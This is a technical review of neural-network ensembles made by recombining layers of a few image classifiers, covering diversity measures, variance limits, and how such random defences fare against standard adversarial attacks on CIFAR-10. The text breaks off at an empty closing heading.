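# Ensembles made by recombining the layers of a few neural networks: diversity, accuracy and resistance to adversarial attack

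## Ensembles, shared weights and adversarial examples

An ensemble combines the outputs of several models that perform the same task, usually by averaging them. Ensembles of neural networks tend to be more accurate than a single network, but each added network takes up as much storage as the one before it. Since 2019 several research groups have tried to avoid this extra storage by recombining layers. They train a few networks of identical structure, called sub-models, and assemble further networks by taking the first layer from one sub-model, the next layer from another, and so on. Each network assembled this way is called a path. M sub-models with L swappable layers give M^L possible paths, but only M networks have to be stored.

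Some of these groups wanted higher accuracy or better estimates of uncertainty. Others wanted a defence against adversarial examples, because a network that changes with every query seems hard to attack. Adversarial examples are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly so that a model gets them wrong. Nearly all the evidence comes from small image classifiers, much of it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes.

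### Layers and ensembles

A neural network for classification is a chain of layers. The first layer computes a list of numbers from the pixel values, the next computes another list from that one, and the last produces a probability for each class. For layers f₁ to f_L,

f(x) = f_L(… f₂(f₁(x)) …)

The weights, the numbers that training adjusts, belong to particular layers. An engineer can therefore replace one layer with another that has the same input and output sizes. The resulting network may no longer classify inputs correctly, because training has fitted each layer to the output of the layers before it.

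A deep ensemble consists of several networks, trained separately from different random starting weights, whose predictions the system averages. Averaging helps to the extent that the members err on different inputs. Suppose three classifiers are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent. A majority vote is then right 89.6% of the time. If all three fail on the same inputs, the vote is right 80% of the time and the two extra networks have bought nothing. Something similar holds for numerical outputs. If each member's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two members have correlation ρ, the error of the average over M members has variance

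ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/M

Adding members to the ensemble shrinks the term divided by M but does not change the term ρσ², which matters a good deal for networks that share layers.

An ensemble's advantage over a single network also depends on the task. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, compared uncertainty methods on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Deep ensembles clearly beat a single network at detecting images unlike the training data. In selective prediction, where a model can give no answer when its uncertainty is high, the single network was highly competitive.

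An ensemble of separate networks needs more storage with each member. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble*, give the example of AlexNet, an early ImageNet network that takes 240 MB, so 100 copies need 24 GB. Computation grows too, since every member has to process every input. Sharing layers between members reduces storage but not necessarily computation, because averaging N paths can still mean running N full networks.

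### Measuring diversity

Diversity is the degree to which the members of an ensemble make different predictions, above all different mistakes. Take three classifiers, A, B and C, and five photographs of cats and dogs:

| Photograph | True class | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | cat | cat | cat |
| 2 | dog | dog | dog | dog |
| 3 | cat | cat | cat | dog |
| 4 | dog | dog | cat | dog |
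| 5 | cat | dog | cat | cat |

The disagreement rate is the share of inputs on which two classifiers give different labels. A and B differ on photographs 4 and 5, so their rate is 2/5, or 0.4, and every other pair has the same rate. Each classifier labels four photographs correctly and no two fail on the same one, so a majority vote labels all five correctly.

Interrater agreement, written κ, works with right and wrong answers instead of labels, and corrects for accuracy: highly accurate classifiers have few chances to differ. If p is the average accuracy and D is the average share of inputs on which one of a pair is right and the other wrong, then

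κ = 1 − D / (2p(1 − p)) = 1 − 0.4/0.32 = −0.25

A κ of 1 means that the classifiers are always right or wrong together. Independent errors give a κ near 0, and lower values mean more diversity. If all three classifiers had failed only on photograph 5, D would be 0, κ would be 1, and the vote would be correct on four of the five photographs.

Kullback-Leibler divergence compares the probabilities behind the labels. For predictions p and q, it is the sum over classes of p·ln(p/q). If A gives photograph 1 a 90% probability of being a cat and B gives it 60%, the divergence of A's prediction from B's is 0.9·ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1·ln(0.1/0.4), about 0.23. Swapping the predictions gives 0.31, so the order matters. Both classifiers label the photograph "cat", so their disagreement on it is zero. A high average divergence can therefore come from differences in confidence alone, so it is weaker evidence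 than disagreement that the classifiers make different mistakes.

### Adversarial examples and attacks

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, define an adversarial example as an image that is close to the original under some measure of distance but that the classifier labels wrongly. Distance is usually measured as the largest change to any single colour value (the ℓ∞ distance). On CIFAR-10, the usual limit is 8/255, or about 0.031, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. This lets the attacker change every colour value by up to 8 on the 0 to 255 scale of an ordinary image file. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and limit.

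In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and weights. Athalye and colleagues also assume that this attacker knows the defence fully, except that if the defence is random, the attacker knows the probability of each choice but not which choice produced a particular answer. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the adversarial example on another model and relies on transferability, the tendency of an example that fools one network to fool another. An adaptive attack is designed around the particular defence. A white-box attack need not be adaptive, since an attacker who has every weight of a random ensemble can still run a standard attack on one fixed draw from it.

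Most attacks use the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The loss is a number that is high when the prediction is wrong, and its gradient gives the direction in which to change each pixel to raise it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step of the full permitted size ε:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss(x, y))

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats a smaller step many times, moving any pixel that exceeds the limit back within it after each step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD.

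The C&W attack, named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, trades off success against the size of the change, which has no fixed limit. It looks for the image x′ that minimizes c·g(x′) + ‖x′ − x‖², where g falls as a wrong class overtakes the right one and the constant c sets the weight given to success. These methods are still in everyday use. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) tests against FGSM, PGD with 20 and 100 steps, and C&W, all at 8/255.

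A randomized classifier uses a randomly drawn network for each query, so the gradient may differ a lot from one draw to the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) therefore averages the gradient over many draws at every step of the attack. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced the method to handle random viewing angles of a physical object, and Athalye and colleagues applied it to random defences. It works because the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients, so an attacker can estimate the gradient from a sample of draws.

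The main defence is adversarial training, in which the network trains on adversarial examples with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues express it as a contest over the weights θ and the perturbation δ:

minimize over θ the average of [ maximum over allowed δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In practice, PGD attacks the current network to find the inner maximum, and an ordinary training step then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images.

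### The best published defences

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests defended classifiers with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. The highest robust accuracy it lists for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is 73.71%, achieved by a large network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained adversarially with 300 million extra synthetic images. This network classifies 93.68% of unaltered images correctly, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also ranks it first. The network of Mądry and colleagues has a robust accuracy of 44.04%. An undefended network classifies 94.78% of the unaltered images correctly and 0.0% of the attacked ones.

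Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, names a network with an added component called MeanSparse as the most robust, at 75.28%, its score under standard AutoAttack. RobustBench also records an attack that replaces MeanSparse's awkward gradients with a smooth approximation, which lowers the score to 73.10%, below the Bartoldson network's.

Making a network robust to adversarial attack lowers its accuracy on ordinary inputs. Across the 98 defended networks in this category, Bunzel puts the average loss at 12.0 percentage points compared with the best undefended network, and at 7.6 points compared with an undefended network of the same or a related architecture.

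### Gradient masking

An attack can also fail because its gradients are useless, although adversarial examples exist within the limit. This is gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine learning conference in 2018 and found that seven depended on it. They broke six of the seven completely and one in part. Adversarial training as Mądry and colleagues practised it held up. They also list behaviours that should make a reader suspicious:

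- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterated one.
- Attacks without access to the weights do better than white-box attacks.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation leaves some accuracy standing.
- Random search near an image finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger perturbation limit does not bring more successes.

*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which concerns classifiers for voting, reports that one network still had 16% accuracy under an iterated attack with a perturbation limit of 255/255. That limit lets the attacker turn any image into any other, so accuracy should have fallen to zero.

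Randomness often causes this problem, but it is seldom the only cause. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) plots the loss of a randomized defence around an image and finds a surface full of spikes, where following the gradient makes no progress. Holding the random choice constant made the surface much smoother, but a marked local minimum remained, so expectation over transformation (EOT) alone might not have been enough to break the defence.

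### Earlier ways to draw many networks from one set of weights

Dropout, a training method from the early 2010s, switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step. Each selection leaves a thinner network, and all the thinner networks share one set of weights. Every unit is normally switched back on for prediction, but if the random switching continues, each query gets a different network. Researchers proposed dropout as a defence for this reason. *Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) generalizes dropout by replacing a unit's value with random noise instead of zero. The noise harms accuracy less near the start of the network because many later layers can still compensate.

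Random Self-Ensemble, a method by Liu and colleagues, adds Gaussian noise before each convolution layer during both training and prediction, then averages the predictions over several noise draws. It stores only one network. Training with the noise was essential. When they added noise only at prediction time, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to about 20% even without an attack. Accuracy on clean images stopped improving after roughly ten draws.

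They tested the defence with a C&W attack that took the randomness into account. At c = 0.03 the network kept 86.06% accuracy, against 8.93% for an undefended one, and at c = 0.2 it kept 34.75%. These figures can't be compared directly with RobustBench's because C&W sets no fixed limit on the size of the perturbation. In their own comparison, adversarial training with PGD did slightly better but took about ten times as long to train. Averaging fifty draws beat using one by about 8 points under weaker attacks but did worse under strong attacks, probably because most of the draws were then wrong.

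Adam, Duvenaud and colleagues (2018) developed the closest forerunner of layer swapping in *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples*. They trained variational autoencoders, networks that compress a signal and rebuild it, to clean up the values passing between layers. Their method randomly inserts or omits the autoencoder at each position, so eight positions give 2⁸ = 256 arrangements (the paper prints 64). An attack built for one arrangement would have a 1-in-256 chance of facing that arrangement again, but this protects the defender only if attacks do not transfer between arrangements.

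Their own measurements show how much that condition matters. LeNet, a small network for handwritten digits, had three positions and eight arrangements. C&W examples built against the arrangement with all three autoencoders fooled it 97.7% of the time. They also fooled the three other arrangements with an autoencoder at the input, at rates from 77.5% to 95.9%, but succeeded at most 0.3% of the time against the three tested arrangements without one there. For this attacker, the arrangements fell into two groups, and having eight of them mattered little.

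Adam and colleagues traced the pattern to the gradients, finding that attacks transferred between arrangements whose gradients pointed in similar directions. They then trained pairs of LeNets to have either parallel or perpendicular gradients. The median transfer rate was about 92% for parallel pairs and 17% for perpendicular ones.

Low transfer between arrangements still did not protect the random system. Existing C&W examples fooled it 14.0% of the time, but C&W run directly against it succeeded 98.4% of the time. An iterated attack is run against one arrangement after another, so it can find a perturbation that fools them all. Adam and colleagues believed that a network of 25 or more layers would have too many arrangements for this to work. They did not test that, and there is reason to doubt it because EOT needs only a sample of the arrangements.

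Dropout randomly draws a thinner network, Random Self-Ensemble a noisy copy of one network, and the 2018 method a single classifier with extra modules. Swapping whole trained layers instead gives a path with as many layers, and as many units in each, as the base network, and all its weights come from training. Two paths can also differ in every layer. However, swapping layers requires storing M networks, and each layer has to work with the output of layers from other sub-models, which ordinary separate training does not ensure.

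## What the number of recombined networks does and does not measure

Papers on layer recombination usually introduce the method by giving the number of networks it can produce. A path uses one of M options for each of its L swappable layers, and the choices are independent, so there are M^L possible paths. With 19 swappable layers, going from two sub-models to three raises storage by half but multiplies the number of paths by about 2,200.

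| Swappable layers or blocks (L) | Paths with M = 2 | Storage with M = 2 | Paths with M = 3 | Storage with M = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 2,048 | 2 networks | 177,147 | 3 networks |
| 19 | 524,288 | 2 networks | about 1.2 billion | 3 networks |
| 50 | about 1.1 × 10^15 | 2 networks | about 7.2 × 10^23 | 3 networks |

The first two rows can describe the same network. *Virtual neural networks* (Hurtik, Vajgl and colleagues, 2026) divides ResNet-20, a small image classifier, into 11 blocks, which gives 2,048 combinations from two sub-models. *Ensemble-in-One* (Cai, Ning and colleagues) swaps each of ResNet-20's 19 convolution layers separately, which gives 524,288. The finer division produces 256 times as many combinations, but two ResNet-20s still have 0.54 million weights in total.

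The count also doesn't depend on how much of the network each choice changes. In *Random Normalization Aggregation for Adversarial Defense*, Dong, Chen and colleagues swap only the normalization layers, which rescale the values passing through the network, so all paths have the same convolution weights. Two versions of each of 20 normalization layers still give 2^20 = 1,048,576 paths, twice as many as in Ensemble-in-One.

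If the sub-models are identical, all M^L paths compute the same function. To check whether training drives the paths towards that state, Hurtik and colleagues measured the Kullback-Leibler divergence between 20 paths after every pass through the training data. The divergence fell at first and then levelled off above zero.

### How much two paths share

The figures below on overlap and duplicates come from simple arithmetic, not published results. They assume that the system picks each layer's sub-model independently and with equal probability.

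Two random paths use the same version of a given layer with probability 1/M, so on average they share L/M layers. With two sub-models, that is half the network, and few pairs are far from this average. When L = 19, about 98% of pairs share between 5 and 14 layers. Dong and colleagues also found about half the layers shared in their system, where random pairs of paths differed in about 10 of the 20 normalization layers.

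The probability that two randomly drawn paths share no layer is (1 − 1/M)^L, where M is the number of sub-models and L the number of layers or blocks in each. For M = 2, this is 1 in 2,048 with 11 blocks and 1 in 524,288 with 19 layers. The probability of drawing the same path twice is equally small, because with two sub-models only one path shares no layers with any given path. More sub-models reduce the overlap. With ten sub-models and 11 blocks, two paths share 1.1 blocks on average and none in 31% of cases, but the method is meant to avoid storing that many networks.

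No more than M paths can be mutually disjoint, because each would need a different version of the first layer and only M versions exist. The M original sub-models already reach this limit.

A weaker requirement is that every pair of paths should differ in more than half of their layers. This also allows surprisingly few paths, as a counting argument from coding theory shows for M = 2. Take K paths and suppose that every pair differs in at least d layers. There are K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so the differences add up to at least dK(K − 1)/2. Now count them layer by layer. If z of the K paths take a given layer from the first sub-model, z(K − z) pairs differ there, which is never more than K²/4. The total over L layers is therefore at most LK²/4, and putting the two limits together gives

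K ≤ 2d / (2d − L), provided that 2d > L

With 11 blocks and d = 6, K is at most 12. With 19 layers and d = 10, K is at most 20, so a designer can pick no more than 20 of the 524,288 paths if every two must differ in most of their layers.

It is less clear whether a designer should try to space the chosen paths evenly over all the possible combinations. Hurtik and colleagues wrote an algorithm that does this, but the networks they trained with it did worse than their baseline, and they could not explain why.

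Random selection can also pick the same path twice. Suppose a system draws 20 paths from 2,048. The probability that all are different is

(1 − 1/2048)(1 − 2/2048) … (1 − 19/2048) ≈ 0.911

which leaves a probability of about 9% that at least two are identical. The figure is higher than intuition suggests because 20 paths form 190 pairs, and any of them can match. Hurtik and colleagues write that identical paths occur "in extremely rare cases". For their ResNet with 20 paths, the probability is this 9%. They also draw 20 paths from EfficientNet, a larger classifier that they cut into nine blocks. It has only 512 combinations, and the probability of a duplicate is about 31%. A duplicate does little harm, but it takes the computation of a full network and only gives one path double weight in the average.

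### Why averaging more paths soon stops helping

The earlier formula for the variance of an ensemble's average also applies to N paths, with s² as the variance of one path's error and r as the correlation between the errors of any two. It comes from adding up N variances of s² and N(N − 1) covariances of rs², then dividing by N²:

(s²/N²) · [N + N(N − 1)r] = s² · (r + (1 − r)/N)

Real pairs of paths overlap to different degrees, so their correlations differ. *Hear Both Sides* (2026), a paper on debates between language models, points out that the formula still holds if r is the average correlation over all pairs. The next table gives the variance of the average as a share of a single path's variance.

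| Paths averaged (N) | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.525 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.208 | 0.505 | 0.802 |
| no limit | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

At r = 0.5, averaging the first ten paths removes 45% of the variance, and adding the next ninety removes less than 5% more. The formula does not include the number of possible paths, M^L, which only limits how many different paths can be averaged. Adding more paths stops helping much long before all of them have been used.

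Weather forecasters express the same limit as an effective ensemble size, the number of uncorrelated members that would give the same variance. *Wave Extremes in the North East Atlantic from Ensemble Forecasts* (2013) gives this size as N/(1 + (N − 1)r). At r = 0.5, twenty paths have an effective size of about 1.9, and adding more paths cannot raise it above 2.

Shared layers are only one source of correlation. *Random Forests as Statistical Procedures* (O'Connell, 2026) studies averages of decision trees, each grown from the same data with its own random choices. Adding trees reduces the variance of the average, but only down to a "covariance floor". The floor exists partly because trees reuse training examples and partly because they arrive at similar rules, which happens even when no two trees see the same example. The proofs concern trees, but neural networks trained on the same photographs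 can make correlated errors for similar reasons, so even two paths with no layer in common need not have independent errors. According to *Understanding Random Forests* (2014), random choices have "no sensible effect on the predictions" if r is close to 1.

Measured accuracy under attack also levels off as paths are added. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2020) recombined the layers of two ResNet-50s in *Robust Ensemble Model Training via Random Layer Sampling Against Adversarial Attack*. This gives about 10^15 paths if all 50 layers are swappable. Under a PGD attack on one path, the average of 5 other paths classified 70.3% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 70.8% for 10 paths and 70.9% for 15. Five paths gave nearly all of the benefit, but the formula does not predict these numbers because it describes variance, not accuracy under attack.

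### A model in which layers only add up

A simple model, derived here from first principles, helps show where any gain over the M original sub-models could come from. In this model, each layer contributes a number that depends only on which sub-model the layer comes from, and the output of a path is the sum of its layers' contributions. c(l, m) denotes the contribution of layer l from sub-model m.

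Each version of a layer occurs in exactly 1/M of all the paths, because the choices for the other layers don't affect it. The average over all M^L paths is therefore

Σ_l (1/M) Σ_m c(l, m) = (1/M) Σ_m [Σ_l c(l, m)]

and the right-hand side is the average of the M original sub-models. For example, take two sub-models with two layers each. The layers of A contribute 3 and 1, and those of B contribute 1 and 5, so A outputs 4 and B outputs 6. The mixed paths output 3 + 5 = 8 and 1 + 1 = 2. All four paths average 5, and so do A and B alone.

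Averaging a random sample of paths reduces the variance less than averaging the M sub-models. Suppose that the contributions also have independent errors with mean zero and equal variance for every version of a layer. The correlation between two paths is then the share of the error variance that comes from their common layers, which averages 1/M. Putting r = 1/M into the variance formula shows that, as the number of paths increases, the variance of their average approaches s²/M, the same as for M independent networks. With two sub-models, averaging ten random paths gives a variance of 0.55s², while averaging the two sub-models gives 0.50s² with a fifth of the computation.

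Recombination therefore gains nothing in this model. Any gain in the average must come from interactions between layers, where the effect of one layer depends on which others it is combined with, or from the way recombination changes the sub-models' training. If the contributions in the example multiply instead of adding, A outputs 3, B outputs 5, and the mixed paths output 15 and 1. The four paths average 6, while A and B alone average 4. Interactions can therefore produce a gain but don't guarantee one, because whether 6 is a better answer than 4 depends on the true value.

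Multiplying layers together is still not enough to justify running many paths. A network with only matrix multiplications and no nonlinear steps computes W_L … W₂W₁x. The average of this product over all the paths equals the product of the averaged matrices, so one network with averaged weights would give exactly the same output as averaging the outputs of 10^15 paths. This equality does not hold for an ordinary network because it has nonlinear steps between its layers.

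The additive model leaves out those nonlinear steps and the fact that each layer works on the output of the layer before it. It also leaves out the nonlinear conversion of outputs into probabilities, which happens before the averaging. It does not include training either, and training on recombined paths changes every layer by making it work with several different preceding layers. A mixed path that was never trained this way may fail, which cannot happen when contributions add.

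Real networks depart from the model. On CIFAR-10, Hurtik and colleagues reached 93.30% accuracy with ten paths through two ResNet-20s, against 92.76% for an average of two ResNet-20s trained separately. Recombination therefore gained about half a percentage point with the same storage. Better training may account for some of this gain. The best of 20 jointly trained paths scored 92.10% on its own, against 91.70% for an ordinary ResNet-20, although picking the best of 20 inflates the first figure.

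### The chance of drawing the attacked path again

Lee and colleagues also use the count as an argument for security. An attacker builds an adversarial example with the gradients of one path, but the system answers with freshly drawn paths, each of which has only a 1/M^L chance of being the attacked one. Because the other paths have different weights and therefore different gradients, Lee and colleagues conclude that the attack will not work properly on them. Dong and colleagues make a similar argument for normalization layers, but add that the defense also requires attacks to transfer poorly between paths.

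The reasoning would suit a password, where a guess that is half right is worthless. As with the 256 arrangements of Adam and colleagues, an adversarial example only has to transfer, here to a path that typically shares L/M layers with the attacked one. Let t be the probability that an example built to fool one path also fools a different path drawn at random. The attack then succeeds with probability

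1/M^L + (1 − 1/M^L) · t

If the transfer rate t is 0.4, the result is 0.4003 with 2,048 paths and 0.4000 with 10^15. Beyond a few hundred paths, adding more barely changes the result, which depends almost entirely on t.

Lee and colleagues' results show that adversarial examples made for one path also work on others. They attacked one random path through their two ResNet-50s, then measured the accuracy of the average of ten newly drawn random paths. The chance that the attacked path was among the ten was about 1 in 10^14, so if the examples worked only on an exact match, accuracy would have stayed at its normal 96.7%. It fell to 65.1% under FGSM with a limit of 0.01 and to 39.2% under PGD with a limit of 0.02. Their colour values run from −1 to 1, so the larger limit corresponds to about 2.5/255, less than a third of the usual one. An undefended network fell further under the same PGD attack,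 to 12.0%. The defence therefore helped, but the improvement reflects imperfect transfer between paths rather than the number of paths.

*Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) describes another random defence, a classifier that randomly transforms each image, as an ensemble of possibly infinitely many networks with the same weights. When the transformations vary continuously, the probability of drawing the same network twice is zero, so the counting argument would imply that the classifier is perfectly safe. The paper instead treats an attack on it as a transfer problem, in which examples built on some members have to fool members the attacker has not sampled. It strengthens the attack with existing techniques for improving transfer.

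Adding members can fail to improve robustness even when the members share no layers. Cai and colleagues reproduce earlier results for ensembles of three, five and eight separately trained networks on CIFAR-10. Under transfer attacks at 8/255, all three ensembles had 0.0% accuracy. Ensembles of the same sizes trained with DVERGE, which teaches each member to resist the adversarial features of the others, scored 53.2%, 57.2% and 63.6%. More members helped only in the DVERGE ensembles, where training had made the members vulnerable to different examples.

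Dong and colleagues provide the clearest comparison because they hold the number of paths fixed. They tried several pairs of normalization types in ResNet-18, a classifier with 20 normalization layers, so each pair in the table below gives 1,048,576 paths. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255, after adversarial training.

| Pair of types | Each type alone | Random mix |
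|---|---|---|
| Batch and instance | 52.16%, 42.76% | 60.69% |
| Batch and layer | 52.16%, 45.44% | 55.67% |
| Group and layer | 45.66%, 45.44% | 46.67% |

The best mix beats the worst by 14 points with the same number of paths. Dong and colleagues attribute the poor result of mixing group and layer normalization, which are closely related, to the similar gradients they produce. Batch and instance normalization have less similar gradients. The three mixes are easier to compare with one another than with the single types, because only the mixes were trained on adversarial examples built on other paths.

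Dong and colleagues also directly measured how well attacks transfer between paths, according to the number of layers in which the paths differ. With batch and instance normalization, paths that differed from the attacked one in 10 of the 20 layers had an average accuracy of 61.09%, very close to the whole random system's 60.69%. Two random paths differ in 10 layers on average, so the system was about as robust as the transfer between typical paths would suggest.

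Even a few networks can help if attacks transfer poorly between them. *Drawing Robust Scratch Tickets* (2021) switches at random between six subnetworks of one ResNet-18 with random, untrained weights. Each subnetwork keeps a different share of those weights, from 5% to 30%, selected by a search that uses adversarial examples. The attacked subnetwork is used again one time in six, which is very weak protection by the counting argument. Yet accuracy under 20-step PGD was 63.93%, compared with 50.19% for a single adversarially trained ResNet-18, although accuracy on unaltered images fell from 81.73% to 77.49%. When the attack averaged its gradients over all six subnetworks, robust accuracy dropped to 57.59%, so a little under half of the apparent gain depended on the attacker ignoring the randomness.

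## Hierarchical random switching (2019): changing blocks at every query

Hierarchical random switching (HRS) answers each query with a network chosen at random, as the six scratch-ticket subnetworks do, but it assembles that network from parts. Xiao Wang, Siyue Wang, Pin-Yu Chen and colleagues introduced it in *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019). Earlier random defences, which add noise or switch off units, lose accuracy on ordinary images as they get stronger. The team wanted a network that changes a lot between queries but still classifies ordinary images almost as well as an undefended one.

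Hierarchical random switching divides a base network into blocks and gives each block several parallel versions, called channels. The channels of a block have the same layers but different weights. For every query, a switcher picks one channel per block at random, and the chosen channels form a path with the architecture of the base network. The system returns that path's answer without averaging over several paths, so a query takes no more computation than the base network.

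The main CIFAR-10 versions have two blocks with 10 to 30 channels each, which gives between 100 and 900 paths. The 30×30 version needs the storage of thirty networks for its 900 paths, while two sub-models cut into ten blocks would give 1,024. But its paths overlap much less, since two random paths have no block in common in 93% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for the two sub-models.

However, the two blocks differ greatly in size. In the code that Wang (2019) published as *Hierarchical Random Switching*, the default first block contains all the convolution layers and the first fully connected layer, and the second contains only the last two layers. *AdvMS* (2020), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, describes a CIFAR-10 network with this layout, and its layer sizes imply that the second block has at most about 6% of the weights. A 10×10 system is therefore closer to ten large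 networks with ten interchangeable endings than to a hundred different networks. Adam and colleagues had found that attacks transferred easily between arrangements that processed the input in the same way. If that also applies here, the number of first-block channels matters more to an attacker than the number of paths.

### Training from the bottom up

Blocks from separately trained networks do not fit together without further training. The seventeenth number leaving the first block might respond to fur in one network and to wheels in another. The HRS team therefore train the blocks in order:

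1. They build M complete networks with different random starting weights and train each one separately.
2. They keep the first block of each network and freeze its weights. These are the M channels of the first block.
3. They put M new, randomly initialized upper parts on top and train them while the switcher keeps changing which frozen channel supplies the input. Each upper part has to classify correctly whichever channel comes before it.
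4. They freeze the second block of each upper part and continue in the same way, with all earlier blocks switching, until the last block is trained.

The order matters because changing an early block alters the input to every later block. Freezing the early blocks gives the later ones a fixed set of inputs to adapt to, although that set becomes more varied with each block. With five channels per block, a third block must process inputs from 25 combinations of earlier channels, with no more weights than it had in the base network.

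The channels differ because of their random starting weights and the randomness of training. This procedure doesn't reward them for differing from one another, and it doesn't use adversarial examples. Chen presented this last point as an advantage in an interview for TechTalks' *How randomness can protect neural networks against adversarial attacks* (2019), because the defender doesn't have to choose in advance which type of attack to train against.

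### Block Switching

In *Block Switching*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) describe a simpler version with only one switching block. They train five networks separately, then replace their upper parts with a single new one that all five lower parts share. They train the whole system again for a few passes, choosing the active lower part at random. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 78.73%, close to the 78.97% average of the five original networks.

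Under a C&W attack, which fooled an undefended network every time, the system gave the attacker's chosen label for 22.2% of the images. With nine channels the figure was 12.1%, although most of the improvement came with the first four. Stochastic activation pruning, an earlier defence that randomly drops units within one network, gave the chosen label 93.3% of the time.

Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the gradients. They sampled the gradient 100 times under each defence and plotted its distribution for several pixels. The values clustered around a single peak under activation pruning but spread over several peaks under Block Switching. They argue that a wider spread makes it harder for the attacker to find a good direction. This is true for an attacker who uses one draw at a time, but because there are only five channels, an attacker with the weights can compute all five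 gradients and average them exactly.

C&W is also a lenient test for a random defence. It searches for the smallest change that works, so it tends to stop just after the current path becomes wrong, when a different path may well still be right. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) advise attackers who rely on transfer to build examples that the source model misclassifies with high confidence. Under a stronger attack, another five-path HRS system gave the attacker's chosen label 85.5% of the time. The systems and perturbation sizes differ, but the gap between 85.5% and 22.2% is large enough to suggest that much of it comes from the choice of attack.

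### Results on CIFAR-10

The HRS team's base network classifies 79.17% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The team attacked HRS with PGD and with CW-PGD, which takes the same steps as PGD but uses the loss function of the C&W attack. Both attacks were targeted, so they succeeded only if the model gave a particular wrong label chosen beforehand. At the usual limit of 8/255, PGD succeeded 51.1% of the time and CW-PGD 54.5%. The other random defences in the comparison failed completely under the same attacks.

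The team also tried two attacks designed for random models. The first was EOT, with ten draws at each step. The second tested how well examples transfer between paths. In this attack, the attacker turns the switcher off, builds an example against one fixed path and submits it to the switching system. HRS remained ahead of the other random defences under both attacks.

To compare defences that trade accuracy for robustness at different rates, the team proposed a defence efficiency score:

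score = (increase in the share of attacks that fail) / (loss of accuracy on ordinary images)

A defence that stops 40% of previously successful attacks and lowers accuracy by 2 percentage points gets a score of 20. In most settings, the average score of HRS was at least five times that of the other random defences.

A defence can score highly by losing almost no accuracy, even if it stops few attacks. One that stops 5% of attacks and loses 0.1 points of accuracy scores 50, more than twice as much as the one that stops 40%. The score is also very sensitive to small differences in accuracy. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so an accuracy near 79% has a standard error of about 0.4 points. When the true loss is that small, chance alone can double or halve the score, and the score becomes negative if measured accuracy happens to rise. A fivefold difference in score between two defences is therefore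 weaker evidence than it looks when one of them loses less than a point of accuracy.

### More paths from the same storage

An appendix to *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* describes an experiment that bears on whether counting paths is useful. The team kept five channels and cut the network into one, two or three blocks. This raises the number of paths from 5 to 25 to 125, while storage stays at five networks. The table shows the results under CW-PGD at 8/255. The last column is calculated from the other figures, assuming that the attack always succeeds against the base network.

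| Blocks | Paths | Attack success | Accuracy on ordinary images | Efficiency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 85.5% | 78.78% | 37 |
| 2 | 25 | 81.2% | 78.74% | 44 |
| 3 | 125 | 65.9% | 74.92% | 8 |

Attack success fell as the number of paths rose, as the designers hoped, but even with 125 paths the attack reached its target about two times in three. If an attack worked only on the path it was built for, success would be about 20% with 5 paths, 4% with 25 and under 1% with 125.

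Attack success also fell unevenly. Each row has five times as many paths as the one before, but the first increase lowered attack success by 4.3 points with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary images, while the second lowered it by 15.3 points and reduced accuracy by 3.8. By the team's own score, the version with the most paths is by far the worst of the three.

Paths overlapped more as blocks were added, so less overlap can't explain the improvement. With one block, the system switches between five complete networks, and different paths share no layers. With three blocks, two random paths share at least one block about half the time. Training may have made the attack harder, since the upper blocks in the second and third versions were trained to work with changing inputs and the five separate networks were not. Another possibility is that the third block handled its 25 possible inputs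 poorly. A path that processes its input poorly may be harder to steer towards one chosen label without being more likely to give the correct one, and this would still count as a success for the defence against a targeted attack.

The experiment changes the number of paths, the position of the cuts and the training at once, so it can't separate their effects. A cleaner test would train one three-block system and restrict the switcher to 5, 25 or all 125 of its paths. Because the weights would be the same in each case, any difference in attack success would come from the number and choice of paths.

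### How strong the attacks were

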